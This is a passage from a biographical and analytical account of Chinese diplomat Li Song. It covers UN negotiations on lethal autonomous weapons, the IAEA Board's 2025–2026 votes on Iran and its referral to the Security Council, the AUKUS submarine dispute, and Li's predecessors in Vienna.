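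The General Assembly's First Committee, which votes by majority, has moved faster. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging work towards a binding agreement. According to the Lieber Institute article, China abstained while the United States and Russia voted against. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on CCW members to move on to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. China abstained again, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), while the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted no. These abstentions fit China's position of supporting a treaty in principle but not yet.

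The expert group in Geneva adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, completing three years of work. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. This description does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn, so it covers far more weapons than China would ban. The report also calls for human command and control, for limits on the targets, duration and area of an operation, and for a way to deactivate a weapon where feasible. It states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

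Some of this resembles China's 2021 paper, especially on human responsibility and on stopping a weapon. The resemblance is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because many other governments had asked for the same things. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that responsibility could not pass to machines.

The report contains no new bans. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and dropped a widely supported ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. That ban would have gone well beyond China's proposal, in which unpredictable learning is only one of five conditions. Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The transcript, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting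 Parties*, also includes a brief statement in which China welcomed the report and supported the continued development of rules within the CCW. China hoped that the conference would agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable" mandate for further work, but did not ask for treaty negotiations.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference endorsed the expert group's report and told the group to "elaborate" a document by 2028. The group will recommend whether that document should be binding. Austria, Brazil and five other states wanted a draft protocol within a year, while the United States proposed a non-binding text and a five-year mandate.

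Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the final night. At about 2:00 the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. Løvold is not a neutral observer, because he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. In the ABC News report, obstruction by Russia and the United States appears only as an accusation by activists and advocacy groups.

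None of these accounts reports what China argued for that week. The outcome suits China's stated position well, because the talks remain in the CCW, proceed by consensus and leave a binding treaty for later. If Russia and the United States were as opposed as Løvold describes, China could have got this result without blocking anything itself. The expert group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

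## Head of China's mission in Vienna since 2023

Li's work in Vienna differs from his work in Geneva mainly because China can be outvoted in Vienna. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva needs consensus, but the IAEA's 35-state executive body, the Board of Governors, can pass a resolution over China's objections. The Board also deals with particular countries and their obligations to inspectors, whereas most of the arguments in Geneva were about texts.

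Besides the bodies that Vindobona lists, Li represents China at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. The test ban organization is still a preparatory commission because the treaty has not entered into force. Most of Li's public statements in Vienna concern the IAEA, and above all Iran.

### Iran before the 2026 votes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement, which obliges it to account for its nuclear material and let the IAEA check. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The IAEA estimates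 that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It is unclear how much survived.

Li already had close working relations with the Iranian mission. In April 2025 he met its new head, Reza Najafi, and offered to strengthen cooperation between the two countries in Vienna, as China's Foreign Ministry reported in *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2025). They also discussed the nuclear issue.

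That November the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution urging Iran to let inspections resume fully. Li (2025) announced in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)* that China would vote against it. He blamed the attacks and the three European states' use of the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal to restore old UN sanctions. He said they had used it just after the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran had agreed in Cairo to resume cooperation, and that forcing through another resolution would "add fuel to the fire".

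The resolution passed with 19 votes, and Iran responded by formally cancelling its Cairo agreement with the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Li's warning was therefore right in the short term, although the agreement had not got inspectors into the bombed sites.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating. On 5 March, Li called for an immediate end to the fighting in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song Under the Agenda Item 5(d)* (Li, 2026). He also cited Grossi's remark that the IAEA saw no structured nuclear weapons programme in Iran. This was a fair point against the attacks, but it left out that Grossi had also been unable to give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

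### The votes of June and September 2026

On 10 June the same four states asked the Board to demand full information about Iran's enriched uranium and access to its nuclear sites. Li (2026), in *H.E. Ambassador Li Song’s Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, called the military strikes the "fundamental reason" why Iran's cooperation had broken down. He noted that Israel had attacked right after the Board's resolution of June 2025. He argued that more resolutions would only raise tensions and that sending the matter to the Security Council was no solution. He wanted the Board to support diplomacy and leave the IAEA's staff to restore cooperation with Iran.

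The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against it. The vote was held behind closed doors, so *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Liechtenstein, 2026) cites diplomats for these figures. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues; *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (Dunya News, 2026) identifies it as Venezuela.

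The four sponsors argued that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, even after an attack. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they complained that for almost a year Iran had withheld information about its four enrichment plants and denied access to them. They welcomed a recent inspection at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged. They also said Iran had one more chance before the Board reported it to the Security Council.

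They took that step on 9 September. The Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, with 8 abstentions and one member again not voting, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The same three states voted against the move.

Li repeated most of his June speech. His one new argument was that the United States and Iran had signed an interim memorandum of understanding in June, after the earlier vote. "Now that the door to negotiations has been opened, it should not be closed," he said, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). By September the memorandum was a weak basis for optimism. ABC News reported that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and that Iran had struck back at American targets in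 Jordan.

China also joined Iran and Russia in a harsher statement. *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, calls the 2025 finding "politically motivated and far-fetched" and says that reporting Iran to the Council had no legal basis. The three governments also considered the restored UN sanctions void, because the Council resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025. They wanted guarantees against further attacks before Iran expanded its cooperation with the agency.

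The four sponsors replied that the Board had no choice. In their September speech, published by the UK government, they pointed out that the IAEA's Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance once it has found it. The Board had put this off at five meetings to give Iran time, and Iran had responded by allowing no inspections since June. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, addressed the safety argument for the same governments, saying the agency itself saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the damaged sites.

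The sponsors had the better legal case. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, so China's objection works only if the June 2025 finding was invalid, and the Board had adopted that finding by a vote. But the Statute sets no deadline, and the sponsors had waited fifteen months, so they chose the moment partly for political reasons.

Li was right that the strikes caused the present dispute over access, since inspectors had been visiting the enrichment plants until then. The strikes don't explain the original finding, which concerned questions Iran had left unanswered since 2019. He also implied that the Board's vote had opened the way for the Israeli attack, and the joint statement said so outright. The only evidence for this is the order of events, and Israel must have planned an operation of that size well before the vote.

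His claim that referral leads nowhere is harder to judge. China voted for the previous referral, in February 2006. The Security Council then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and China could have vetoed any of them. Li presented the 2015 deal as proof that diplomacy works, but it came after years of these sanctions. The 2026 referral, however, will probably achieve little because Russia and Li's own government can veto any new measures, so he could predict its failure with some confidence.

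China also found little support in the votes. Governments join and leave the Board each autumn, so the same 35 states voted in November, June and September. Support for the resolutions rose from 19 to 21 and then 23. Chile and Peru sponsored the September text but not the June one, so they may be the two states that switched. Li often says that China stands with the developing countries, but the largest of them on the Board (Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt and Thailand) abstained both times rather than vote with it, according to Xinhua's *Political confrontation cannot solve Iranian nuclear issue* (2026) and a later Xinhua report.

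Neither side has got what it wanted. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that at the Board on 19 November 2026 the four states were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", and that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

### The AUKUS submarines

Li's other long-running dispute at the Board is about AUKUS, the partnership under which the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Inspectors cannot routinely check a reactor aboard a submarine at sea. Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement allows special arrangements for nuclear material in naval propulsion.

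China had put AUKUS on the Board's agenda in November 2021, before Li arrived. Two years later he told the Board that the plan went against the purpose of the NPT and was "a typical act of double standard", according to Xinhua's *China seeks intergovernmental talks on AUKUS-related risks* (2023). He wanted all member states to discuss the plan, and said the three partners and the IAEA's Secretariat should not settle the inspection rules alone before the members reached a consensus. Russia, Egypt, Algeria, Pakistan, Iran and Cuba supported further talks. China could use such talks to delay the submarines for as long as it withheld its agreement.

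The AUKUS partners gave a detailed answer on 11 June 2026, the day after the Iran vote. They said that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval reactors, that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment level under the relevant safeguards, and that the IAEA has the authority to negotiate with a member state in confidence. They also accused China of manipulating the agenda for political purposes (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS*, 2026). Fox told the same meeting that Australia had met all its reporting duties and was still discussing the Article 14 arrangement with the IAEA (*Any other business (AUKUS partners' update)*, 2026).

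China's Foreign Ministry said in 2021 that the Board had created the agenda item by consensus, but the partners say that the item has never had consensus support. Both statements could be defensible if the Board adopted the agenda without a vote despite some members' objections to the item.

The law largely supports Australia, because Article 14 exists for this purpose. Li's best point is that the article has almost never been used, so another country could later cite Australia's arrangement as a precedent for keeping weapons-usable uranium away from normal inspections. The partners promise that the arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action", but they don't say whether the Board could reject it, which is what China most wants to know.

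Li's positions on Iran and AUKUS are hard to reconcile. He asks the Board to hold back and let the Secretariat work on Iran, but wants member states to take part in the Secretariat's negotiations on AUKUS. The Western states have the opposite preferences, but their inconsistency is easier to justify because the Board has found Iran in breach of its obligations and has made no such finding about Australia.

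### Development, crime and AI

Li says less about arms when he addresses a general audience. In an October 2025 interview with the magazine *Society*, which China's Foreign Ministry published as *China is a Trustworthy Partner* (2025), he spoke mostly about the UN's 80th anniversary and President Xi's proposals for global governance. He said development mattered most to poorer countries and called for them to have more seats on the IAEA's Board. He also condemned the strikes on Iran.

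Li mentioned AI once in the interview, in a list of areas where China wanted more international cooperation for the benefit of developing countries. He did not mention its military uses, the subject of the paper he had presented in Geneva. UNIDO's *His Excellency Li Song* also lists him as a speaker at the opening session of the organization's forum on AI in industry on 12 December 2024. The theme was inclusive and sustainable manufacturing, so he probably treated AI as a development issue there too.

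Li shares the work on crime with specialists from Beijing. He attended a UN event in November 2025 for the 25th anniversary of the convention against organized crime, and praised China's record in carrying out the convention. A Justice Ministry official gave China's statement in the general debate, according to China's Foreign Ministry.

### His predecessors

Li's route to Vienna was common among Chinese arms control diplomats. Hu Xiaodi, Cheng Jingye and Wang Qun all served as disarmament ambassador in Geneva before heading the Vienna mission. The exception was Wang's predecessor, Shi Zhongjun, who had neither held the Geneva post nor led the Department of Arms Control.

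Wang's career most closely matches Li's. According to the UN Information Service, Wang joined the ministry in 1985 and worked in its international organizations department from 1993 to 1995, when Li was also there. Both men were in the Department of Arms Control from 1998 to 2001 and again in 2006–2007, when Wang was a deputy director-general. Li must have known Wang well before succeeding him in Vienna.

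The main difference is that Wang ran the department from 2014 to 2018, between his Geneva and Vienna posts. Cheng had also led it. Fu Cong, Li's predecessor in Geneva, went on to head it too, but was later posted to Brussels and New York instead of Vienna. Li has presented Chinese arms control policy abroad for years, but his UN biography lists no term as director-general of the department that prepares it.

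Li was still head of the mission on 6 November 2026, when he hosted an event at the UN's Vienna headquarters for the 55th anniversary of the People's Republic taking China's UN seat. Nearly 200 people attended, including Grossi and the heads of UNIDO and the test ban organization, according to China Military Online's *中国常驻团在维也纳联合国总部举办新中国恢复联合国合法席位55周年主题活动*. Li had then been in Vienna for about three years and eight months. Wang had stayed for about four and a half years, so it would not be unusual for Li to be replaced in 2027.
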